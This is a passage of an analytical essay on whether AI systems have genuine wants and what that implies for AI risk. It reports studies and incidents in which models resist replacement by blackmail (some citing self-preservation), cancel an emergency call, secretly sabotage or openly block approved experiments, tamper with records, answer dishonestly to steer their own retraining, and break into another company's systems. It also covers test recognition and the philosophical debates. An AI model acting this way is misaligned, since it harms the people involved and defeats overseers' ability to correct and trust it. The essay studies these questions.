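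In one of those changes, the researchers told some models that their replacement would have the same goals, and the models still blackmailed. This is hard to explain if blackmail was only a means to the business goal. Suppose the invented warehouse agent's score counted every order the warehouse shipped, and an equally good agent took over the moment a manager switched it off. The warehouse would ship 1,000 orders either way, so the agent would gain nothing by disabling the switch. Some models wrote that they did not trust the replacement, which would make blackmail useful to the business goal again. Others wrote that "self-preservation is critical", as if staying in operation were a goal in itself. The models may also have been continuing a familiar kind of story, in which a machine learns it will be shut down and fights back.

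In the most extreme scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room during an emergency, and the model could cancel the call for help. Most of the models cancelled it, some in up to 94 per cent of runs. The researchers called this scenario highly contrived. Anthropic emphasised that its tests limited the models' choices (Fortune, 2025). The researchers had not seen such behaviour in real use and had left out safeguards such as human review of the model's messages.

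### How models of 2026 behave

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has had a blackmail rate of zero in this test. The company now thinks the behaviour came largely from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Later training had failed to remove it because most of that training was ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools.

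Attempts to fix the problem suggest that the behaviour was deep-seated. When Anthropic trained a model on examples of good conduct in very similar scenarios, the model's rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included reasoning about values, the rate fell to 3 per cent. A much smaller set of examples worked just as well, even though in them a user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and on stories about AI systems that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

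A rate of zero is less reassuring if the model recognises the test. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the model often wrote that it was in a test, so the company did not trust the results to represent what the model would do in a real emergency. Later evidence suggests that recognising a test has a modest effect. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test. The model's blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 per cent. Because the researchers changed the signals directly, this is better evidence of a causal link than the earlier comparison between 55.1 and 6.5 per cent.

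An outside replication also found no blackmail. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports no harmful action in 48 runs of the blackmail and espionage scenarios. There were only three runs for each combination of model, scenario and prompting method, however. A model that blackmails 7 per cent of the time would get through three runs without doing so with probability

0.93³ ≈ 0.80.

The paper itself concludes that a real test will need harder scenarios that are less widely known.

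New scenarios still produce misconduct. In July 2026, Lynch and colleagues published simulations with models from six developers. In one, a model working for an AI company objects to an experiment, but its managers approve it anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. The other 11 models made only one secret change in 220 runs combined, although many openly blocked or altered the work without permission. The researchers looked for scenarios in which models would misbehave, and adjusted this one partly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the figures can't be used to rank the models or estimate how often this would happen in practice.

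In another simulation, a company founder asks the model to help hide a payment from investors. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in none. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) also tests agents whose employer's interests conflict with the law, and reports a gap in the agents' training. These are cases of misuse because a person intends the crime, so they provide little evidence about the bridging premise.

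Lynch and colleagues also describe an incident outside the laboratory, in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains free software after he rejected its contribution. As in the blackmail study, the agent tried to get a decision reversed by damaging someone's reputation.

### The comparison with ape-language research

Christopher Summerfield and his colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, think researchers have read too much into experiments like these. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares them with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for similar results from his chimpanzee, Nim. When he recorded Nim's sessions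 and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting them. In his best-known "sentence", which was 16 signs long, Nim did little more than ask repeatedly for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues criticize research on AI "scheming", by which they mean the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want. They argue that much of the evidence is anecdotal, that many studies lack a hypothesis or a proper control, and that researchers have no agreed theory of what would count as scheming. They also object that researchers describe models as "willing" or "pretending" when the results do not justify such words.

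The complaint about anecdotes hardly applies to the blackmail study, because Anthropic's researchers varied the scenario and reported rates, as Terrace's remedy required. But the complaint about contrived scenarios is strong. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the story ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under heavy pressure. The study can show how a model behaves under those conditions, but we can infer very little from its figure of 96 per cent about how often an office assistant would blackmail someone.

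They also suggest that an alarming story can make ordinary confusion look sinister. Suppose someone tells a model to recommend one dessert, then tells it that another is better. If it wavers between them, nobody concludes that it threatens humanity. Perhaps a model that wavers between finishing its task and accepting a shutdown is no different. That may well be true of what happens inside the model, but the consequences differ. A customer who gets the wrong dessert loses very little, whereas an executive who receives a threat may lose his marriage or give in.

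Summerfield and colleagues accept that a model can do harm while following instructions, but they find this much less worrying than a model that forms malign goals. They write that if models are fully compliant, "you can tell them what to do". That is a sensible reason to worry less if the models really are compliant, but the models tested in 2025 still blackmailed in 37 per cent of runs after the researchers had told them not to use personal affairs as leverage.

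Lynch and colleagues have since run an experiment with the kind of control that the critics asked for. They gave models 18 transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had followed its instructions. The correct answer was always no. They then changed one sentence, which stated how the developer would use the answers:

- In one version, transcripts with the answer "no" would serve to train future models out of such behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong answer 74.4 per cent of the time.
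- In the other version, transcripts with the answer "yes" would serve this purpose. It gave the wrong answer 3.3 per cent of the time.

The transcripts and the correct answers were the same in both versions, so the stated consequence must have changed the model's output. This is good evidence that the model looked ahead, and it doesn't depend on interpreting the model's reasoning. The effect was much smaller in models from other developers, though the transcripts concerned matters on which Claude models often take a moral stand. The effect also depended heavily on wording. When the researchers stated explicitly that a refusal counts as not following instructions, whatever the reason, Claude Opus 4.8 answered correctly in 92.2 per cent of cases.

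### Models that echo human stories

Another objection is that the models were playing a part. Language models learn to continue human writing, which includes many stories about machines that turn on their makers. Given a scene with an imminent shutdown and a guilty secret, a model may simply continue the story. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone.

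In *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), Amanda Gefter takes a similar view, arguing that tales of AI developing a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models. Gefter opens with a story the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told on television, in which GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots, and lied to the worker about having poor eyesight. Gefter calls his version wildly misleading. Summerfield and colleagues explain that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model could not use the web.

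Anthropic largely agrees about where the blackmail came from. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* quotes the company as saying that the original cause was "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving". Training on documents that included stories about well-behaved AI reduced blackmail. This fits the explanation but does not confirm it, because Anthropic combined the stories with descriptions of the character it wanted Claude to have.

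If the explanation is right, the study does not show that language models have a drive of their own to survive, and we should not infer from Claude's threats that it fears being switched off or is waiting for a chance to escape. Many people drew these conclusions from the results.

The executive is in the same position whether or not the model was playing a part. An actor's threatening letter is harmless as a stage prop, but if a stagehand mailed it to a real address, the person who opened it would have good reason to be frightened. An email agent with a working mailbox can send real threats even if it writes them in a role. The software maintainer's experience suggests that this can happen with real tools, whether or not that agent was playing a part.

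If the objection is right, the risk is lower in one respect, because a role that depends on the wording of a scene is likely to end when the scene changes, whereas a lasting aim would survive. Ward (2025) notes in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* that irrelevant features of a prompt may change how language models behave, and he is more inclined to call a system an agent if it pursues coherent goals across many settings.

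Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose that one company's agent has a 10 per cent chance of slipping into a harmful role in any session, independently of what happened before. Another company has many agents, and one in ten of them has a lasting harmful aim. If a single session is enough to do the harm, the chance is 10 per cent in both companies. If the harm requires the same aim in five sessions in a row, the chance for the first company's agent is

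0.1⁵ = 0.00001,

or 1 in 100,000, while an agent picked at random from the second company still has a 1 in 10 chance. Role-play is therefore a good reason to worry less about patient schemes that last for months. It gives much less comfort about a threat that takes one email.

But the sessions may not be independent. If an agent saves notes from one session and reads them in the next, it may resume the role. A company may also give the same badly worded instructions to thousands of copies at once. And if behaviour depends on small cues, a test may be a poor guide to what happens in an office, where the cues are different. Someone who explains the blackmail as role-play should therefore also be cautious about the zero rates of newer models.

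### Whether language models have beliefs and desires

So far the argument has granted the dismissal's first premise, that AI systems have no genuine intentions. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject it outright. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that systems like ChatGPT are full cognitive agents, with beliefs, desires, plans and intentions. They start from everyday observation. When someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They then add a series of links between one mental state and another:

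1. A system that regularly answers questions correctly knows things.
2. A system that acts has intentions.
3. A system that has intentions has the goal of carrying them out.
4. A system that can select actions to reach its goals, and answers to fit questions, can reason.

Applied to the blackmail study, the argument would start from Claude's threat against Johnson. A threat is an action, so Claude intended to make it and therefore had a goal.

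Cappelen and Dever treat this behaviour as evidence of a mind, not as all there is to having one, so they can allow that something like Searle's Chinese room might answer questions without understanding them. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we conclude that he is the murderer. We can imagine an innocent explanation, but we would need a reason to believe it before we changed our minds. Similarly, a sceptic has to identify something that minds require and show that language models lack it.

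They also object to the common dismissal of language models as "just autocomplete". A van Gogh is pigment suspended in oil, but it doesn't follow that it is *just* that. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers what a model cannot do directly from how it works. It does not show that the model has a mind, since a simple phone keyboard really is just autocomplete.

Their first step is the easiest to doubt. Many people felt that ELIZA, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s, understood them. Cappelen and Dever reply that this impression soon fades with ELIZA but persists with current models. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, answer that models often become less accurate in long conversations. Even if they stayed accurate, a more convincing performance might only strengthen the illusion of understanding. They prefer the term "agentic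 tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy but without humanlike intentions. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that a chatbot's sentences can be meaningful even if the chatbot does not intend to communicate anything.

Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein are more cautious. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, they ask what existing theories of mind require and whether language models meet those requirements. They find good evidence that models represent the world. One example is a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or describing the board. A separate program could work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent. The model had apparently built up a picture of the board.

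Representing a game board does not amount to wanting to win. On most theories, beliefs and desires also involve stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein think it is an open question whether language models have these. The blackmail study fits their doubt well. A model that threatened Johnson in 96 of 100 runs seemed to want to stay in operation, but a few added instructions reduced the figure to 37.

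The software around a model may supply some of the missing stability. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes "language agents", which store their beliefs, desires and plans as sentences in files. The model takes these files as input when it selects an action, so the sentences play much the same role as a person's beliefs and desires. Searle would reply that sentences in a file, like those in a book, are about things only because people use them that way, so storing them gives the model no beliefs of its own.

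The dispute is unlikely to end soon. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disagreements to deep differences over the nature of language and thought. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that Cappelen and Dever's position is neutral about consciousness. If Searle is right that only a system capable of consciousness can have intentions, Cappelen and Dever must also show that Claude could be conscious to establish that it intends anything.

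### What the answer would change

Accepting Cappelen and Dever's view would not refute the role-play objection. Actors have beliefs and intentions, and they still do not want what their characters want. Claude might really intend to write the next line of a thriller without having any lasting desire to avoid replacement. For predicting behaviour, it matters more whether the aim is stable than whether it is real:

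| Change to the experiment | If the model has a stable aim of avoiding replacement | If the story prompts it to play a role |
|---|---|---|
| Present the same facts without the air of a thriller | About as much blackmail | Much less blackmail |
| Offer an honest way to stop the replacement that works just as well | The model uses the honest way | The model may blackmail anyway |
| Start a new session on an unrelated task | The model still tries to avoid replacement | The model gets on with the task |
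| Repeat the experiment without changes | About as much blackmail | About as much blackmail |
| Replace the fictional executive with a real one | He receives the threat | He receives the threat |

Researchers can test the first three predictions without deciding whether a model has a mind. The evidence so far is mixed. Some models blackmailed when their replacements shared their goals. This is easier to explain if the models aimed to stay in operation for its own sake, or were following a familiar story, than if they were only serving the company. Instructions and retraining strongly affected the models' behaviour, which counts against a deeply rooted aim, though people also change their behaviour when given orders. The study's runs were separate, so they could not show whether any aim would last until the next day.

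Searle and Cappelen and Dever would not disagree about anything in the table. Searle accepts that a machine without a mind could behave exactly like a person, so he can expect an unconscious model to persist for as long as a conscious one. Dennett thinks something is a believer if the intentional stance succeeds in predicting its behavior. He would be readier to credit a model with a desire if the same aim kept turning up in new settings, but he would still have to run the experiment to find out whether it did.

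Whether the model had genuine intentions affects how we describe and judge what happened. Summerfield and colleagues hold that a deceiver must keep an accurate picture of the truth as well as give false information. By that standard, Claude Sonnet 3.6's email to Johnson's wife was a deception if the model had such a picture. Otherwise the email was only false, though it would still have misled her, and Boudry would add that the model had no stake in deceiving her. The answer could also affect whether people owe anything to a model before they replace it, since many philosophers think that frustrating a desire can harm whoever has it.

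In a reply to critics of their work on the survival of humanity, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite Claude's blackmail as one of several recent failures to make AI systems behave as people want. They add in a footnote that at least one of them takes talk of an AI system's goals literally, but their argument about the danger would work just as well if none of them did.

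## The 2026 dispute over whether AI wants anything

The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, once relied on a version of this dismissal but has since given it up. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether AI might kill everyone. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recalls mainly arguing that an AI would need to have wants in order to want to kill us all, and that it was not clear it would have any. The recording never appeared. He suspects this was mostly because he took the danger much less seriously than Yudkowsky did and had little to say that would interest him.

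Gowers sorts the arguments in such a debate into layers. The bottom layer is what occurs to people when they first think about the subject, the next is the usual replies, and so on. He now puts nearly everything he said in January 2025 in the bottom layer.

Gowers started to think harder about the subject in September 2026, when the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and asked him to join its scientific advisory panel. Gowers accepted because he did not know how worried he ought to be. He had been avoiding the question, partly because he feared an alarming answer would bring moral responsibilities he did not want. He then read Yudkowsky and Soares's book in a day. He remains very uncertain and says he is not trying to persuade anyone of a particular view.

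### From felt urges to trained aims

Gowers gave up the argument about wants because he now uses the word differently. Cheung's *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means* quotes his definition of an AI's wants: "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", where the AI has those aims as a result of its training. This definition sets aside felt urges and is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by wanting.

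This usage has precedents in ordinary English. Cheung points out that "want" meant "lack" in the thirteenth century and "need" in the fifteenth, and came to mean "desire" only in the eighteenth. People still say that a motor wants a tune-up, or that a cat scratching at the door wants to come in, without first asking what the cat feels. Claims about wants in this sense are about behaviour, so an observer can check them.

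Gowers has not refuted the premise that AI systems lack genuine intentions, because he addresses functional goals instead. Searle could accept everything in the new definition and call what it describes as-if intentionality. But functional goals are the right subject for a question about danger.

The definition still has weaknesses. "Reasonable to think of" leaves as much to the observer's judgment as "may be interpreted" did in Rosenblueth and colleagues' account of purpose. Because the definition mentions training, it also attributes wants to a chess program that learned its scoring rule but not to one whose programmers wrote the same rule by hand, which is odd because the two would play identical moves. And since even a chess program can have wants under this definition, knowing that a system has them tells us very little about whether it is dangerous.

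Gowers cites as evidence an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems while trying to pass a security test. He thinks this and many similar incidents have shown "beyond all reasonable doubt" that AI can have the kind of wants people were worried about. The incident is good evidence of goal-directed behaviour, and it happened to a real company, unlike the blackmail of the fictional Kyle Johnson. But the agents broke in to pass the test, and nothing about the incident suggests that they wished anyone harm or had aims that would outlast the test.

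The incident changed how some people felt about AI risk more than what they believed. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, describes finding Yudkowsky's arguments intellectually convincing in 2022 but doing little about them because the danger did not seem real. Gowers, by contrast, had an argument for not worrying and had to find out what was wrong with it.

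It is easier to say that a trained system wants something than to say what it wants. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward, and that behaviour may be aimed at something that merely went along with the reward. Cheung therefore concludes too quickly that a model trained with a reward wants the reward because it becomes very good at getting it. Natural selection favoured the ancestors of *E. coli* for leaving descendants, but the bacterium swims towards nutrients. An agent that developers reward when its code passes the tests might come to steer towards passing tests, working code or a satisfied user. These usually coincide in training, so the developers may not learn which one the agent steers towards until they differ.

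### Three probabilities

Gowers divides the risk of extinction into three questions. In Cheung's notation the chain is

*P*(doom) = *P*(*W*) × *P*(*K* | *W*) × *P*(*A* | *K*, *W*).

Here *W* means that AI has wants, *K* that it wants to kill us, and *A* that it has the power to do so. The vertical bar means "given", so *P*(*K* | *W*) is the probability that an AI wants to kill us if it has wants. Gowers puts *P*(*W*) at "basically 100%".

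Some invented figures show how much this leaves open:

| Reader | AI has wants | If so, it wants to kill us | If so, it can | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts that AI has wants | 5% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| The same reader, after accepting Gowers's definition | 100% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Accepts wants, doubts the rest | 100% | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Accepts wants, fears the rest | 100% | 90% | 90% | 81% |

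The reader who accepts the definition ends up with a risk estimate 20 times as high as before. But the last two readers agree completely about whether AI wants anything, and their estimates differ by a factor of 810. Proving that AI has goals would not settle the argument, and neither would proving that today's systems are harmless.

Even the least worried of these readers has some reason to care, because a 0.1 per cent chance of losing 8.2 billion people is an expected loss of 8.2 million lives. Gowers uses the same arithmetic to explain why reducing the probability by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth mathematicians' time.

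### What the chain leaves out

The chain gives the whole risk only if AI without wants could not kill everyone. The full formula has two terms:

*P*(doom) = *P*(doom | *W*) × *P*(*W*) + *P*(doom | not *W*) × *P*(not *W*).

The chain keeps the first term and drops the second. Suppose "wants" means felt urges, as it seems to have done in the argument of January 2025, and the chance that AI has them is 5 per cent. Suppose also that AI would have a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone whether or not it felt anything. The full formula gives

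0.1 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.10,

or 10 per cent, whereas the chain gives 0.5 per cent. To drop the second term is to assume that a machine that feels no urges cannot kill us, which is the bridging premise again. Gowers's new definition largely removes the problem. Hardly any capable system would lack wants in his sense, so the term he drops is close to zero.

A smaller gap is that an AI might kill people as a side effect without wanting to, as builders kill the ants under a skyscraper. Gowers's second probability covers such cases only if "wants to kill us" includes having any goal that would kill us if the AI pursued it.

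### Pinker on intelligence and motives

The most public quarrel of the autumn was between the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. On 20 September Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, arguing that such debates are a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous", including one in which a machine turns our bodies into paperclips.

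That machine has a goal but no malice, so one can't dismiss it by saying that computers have no malice. Pinker's best-known argument about motives is different. He made it in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), where, as he recalls in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), he expressed his scepticism about such scenarios. He argued that people who fear a robot uprising confuse intelligence with motivation, and that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". In human beings, reasoning comes with a taste for dominating rivals because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both. Engineers who design an intelligent system need not combine the two.

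In the same passage, Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, so on his account an intelligent machine has a goal. He denied that its intelligence would give it the goal of ruling over us. His claim is about which goals a machine will have, which differs from dismissing AI risk because machines lack genuine intentions. It depends on neither a theory of consciousness nor the premise that harm requires such intentions. Boudry and Drexler argue along similar lines.

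Bostrom agrees with Pinker that intelligence does not determine a system's goals, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. If a very capable system could have almost any goal, its intelligence gives us no reason to expect kindness either, and resources would help it reach most of the goals it might have. Pinker's conclusion therefore also depends on nothing else pushing a capable system towards power. Training on human writing might do so, since people in books scheme and fight for survival, and so might training that rewards an agent for never giving up.

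His long November essay opens with such a case, quoting *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI exterminates humanity after finding people "too much of an impediment". The AI has been covering the land with factories and solar panels, and people are in the way. It does not need a primate's love of dominance to do this, so Pinker's point about evolution does not rule the story out. The story may still be very unlikely. The forecasters named 2027 as the single most likely year, which Pinker notes was then about six weeks off, though he adds that their median estimates were somewhat later.

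*Enlightenment Now* also argues against stories in which a machine carries out an instruction too literally. Pinker found it absurd that people could be clever enough to build an all-powerful AI yet foolish enough to give it control of the world untested, or that the AI could be brilliant yet misunderstand what they had asked for. His point about testing has some force, since developers do test their systems and have held some back. His point about misunderstanding is weaker, because a model can correctly describe what people would object to and still do it. In the blackmail study, Grok 3 Beta wrote that using the affair was unethical and then went ahead.

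### Alexander's reply

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, addresses the four arguments he finds in Pinker's letter. In the first, Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a quantity that rises from animals through dull and smart humans to an all-knowing machine. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

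A plan to overpower humanity would depend on many facts about people and machinery that nobody can work out by pure thought. An AI would have to try things, which takes time and may attract attention. In Gowers's chain, this argument bears on whether an AI *could* kill us, not on whether it wants anything.

Alexander answers that his case doesn't rest on doubtful philosophy. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will overtake us. He expects progress to level off eventually but sees no good argument that it will do so just short of human ability. He also reminds Pinker of a 2022 dispute over models that could not say how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then one more. Pinker guessed that larger models would still make such mistakes. GPT-4 could do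 the sum, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids.

He answers the objection that there is no single thing called intelligence by pointing to correlations between abilities. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates. Across generations of AI, the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training for each task.

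Alexander's argument about progress is much stronger than Pinker's. But Pinker's remark about experiment still holds, because a system can be far cleverer than any person and not know what is behind a locked door. How much this protects us depends on how much a system can find out through the tools people connect it to, and people are connecting it to a great many tools.

Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), Pinker calls such estimates "moods with decimal points". The criticism would also apply to Gowers's chain, because multiplying three guesses only produces another guess. The chain is more useful for finding out where two people disagree. Robbins, who writes in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, observes that Pinker and Alexander agree that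 AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. In this account, they disagree only about what kind of thing AI is.

### Must strange aims be deadly ones?

The most useful disagreements are among people who accept that AI systems have aims. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will give AI systems motivations quite unlike ours, and that this would be fatal once they are powerful enough. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith grants that the motivations would be strange but disputes that this would be fatal, arguing that an AI with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter".

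Image recognition gives a rough idea of how that could be true. Researchers can construct a patterned smudge that a program confidently labels as a school bus, which shows that the program does not recognize buses the way we do. It may still sort a family's holiday photographs without a mistake, because the smudge doesn't appear in them. Similarly, an AI might behave well in every situation it encounters while having peculiar preferences about situations that never come up.

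Carlsmith wants enough control over the motives and options of each generation of AI systems to use their work in making the next generation safe. This is a more modest goal than building an AI that people could trust with anything forever, and perhaps a reachable one. But the most important situations to test include a real chance to escape human control, which developers cannot safely offer a powerful system. They have to rely on imitations, which models sometimes recognise.

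Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, argues against inferring that an AI with goals will seize control. "Instrumental convergence" usually refers to Bostrom's claim that different final goals share some intermediate ones. Arepo, who writes under a pseudonym and disclaims any expertise, thinks people have defined the idea too vaguely for it to predict much. Arepo finds even the most charitable reading a poor guide to how AI systems behave, including in the July incident.

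The complaint about vagueness is fair for slogans, but we can make the idea precise for a particular system. The invented warehouse agent gained by disabling its off switch when its score covered a month's orders, but gained nothing when its score covered only the next order. So the tendency depends on the details of the goal, as Arepo might expect, and we can calculate it from those details. Arepo also quotes the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who writes that the dangers of AI "are not easily identified from the armchair". If so, nobody can rule them out from the armchair either, and we need experiments like the ones on blackmail and on simulated markets.

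### The machine that waits

Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, is blunter than any of them. In an interview for the magazine Quillette (Lehmann, 2026, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*), he describes a public fear that AI systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and decide to wipe us out, and calls this "complete and absolute nonsense". Like Searle, he is rejecting a story about resentment, but the scenarios that Bostrom and Gowers take seriously don't involve AI coming alive or feeling exploited.

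Kaplan does not conclude that AI is harmless. He compares a chatbot to a dog that can bark but can't bite, and says the comparison doesn't extend to agents. He wants the public to attend to nearer dangers, such as cybersecurity and faulty products.

It is tempting to add that even a superintelligent machine would just sit there until someone gave it some input. A language model does work like this. It turns an input into an output and then stops, and nothing goes on inside it until the next input arrives. But the input need not come from a person. In an agent, ordinary software builds each new input out of the last one:

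*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + *f*(*x*ₜ) + *r*ₜ.

Here *x*ₜ is the text the model receives at step *t*, *f*(*x*ₜ) is what it writes in response, *r*ₜ is the result of the software carrying out that response, and the plus signs mean joining text end to end. A person supplies *x*₁, and in a 500-step run the software assembles the other 499 inputs.

The software can also supply the first input. A personal agent that manages someone's email may start whenever a message arrives, or at seven each morning, and reply while its owner is asleep. The model still waits for input each time, but the owner doesn't have to ask for anything. A defender of the bridging premise can point out that the owner did ask once, when setting the agent up. But that first request may not cover everything the agent does later, as the July incident shows. OpenAI started the agents and gave them a test to pass, but did not ask them to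 break into another company.

There is some truth in the picture of AI as a machine that waits to be started. A model that is not running cannot plan anything, and people can decline to run it. But this is reassuring only as long as they do decline, and most customers value an agent that acts without reminders more than one that needs them.

### Who still relies on missing intentions

Of the people in this dispute, Gowers comes closest to making the dismissal itself, because in January 2025 he doubted that AI had wants and took that doubt as a reason not to worry. Kaplan relies on the same premises when he mocks the idea of machines that wake up and rebel, but not when he discusses agents. Pinker's argument from *Enlightenment Now* uses neither premise. According to Robbins, Alexander believes that a machine can have goals its builders never intended, which is a claim about functional goals.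 Carlsmith grants that AI systems will have motivations. Shea accepts that AI agents have purposes but denies that these are their own. Boudry says AI wants "nothing much", meaning that it has no evolved interests.

The dismissal persists more in popular writing. *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?* (Cashmore, 2026) begins with it. Cashmore, a sociologist, thinks we imagine AI rising against us because we credit it with human emotions and drives, which machines do not have. Read alone, this opening would reassure a reader.

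But Cashmore then points out that, on Darwin's theory, a living thing can survive without any conscious desire to survive. An AI system that rewrote its own code to compete for resources could therefore develop a tendency to preserve itself without feeling anything. He accepts the dismissal's first premise, that machines lack human drives, but rejects the bridging premise, that this makes them safe.

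Cashmore's reason for concern is narrower than it needs to be. He imagines a system that competes for resources and changes itself, which is close to what Müller and his co-authors call evolvable AI. Boudry could reply that people still decide which systems have successors. But the warehouse agent didn't need to change its own code to benefit from disabling its off switch.
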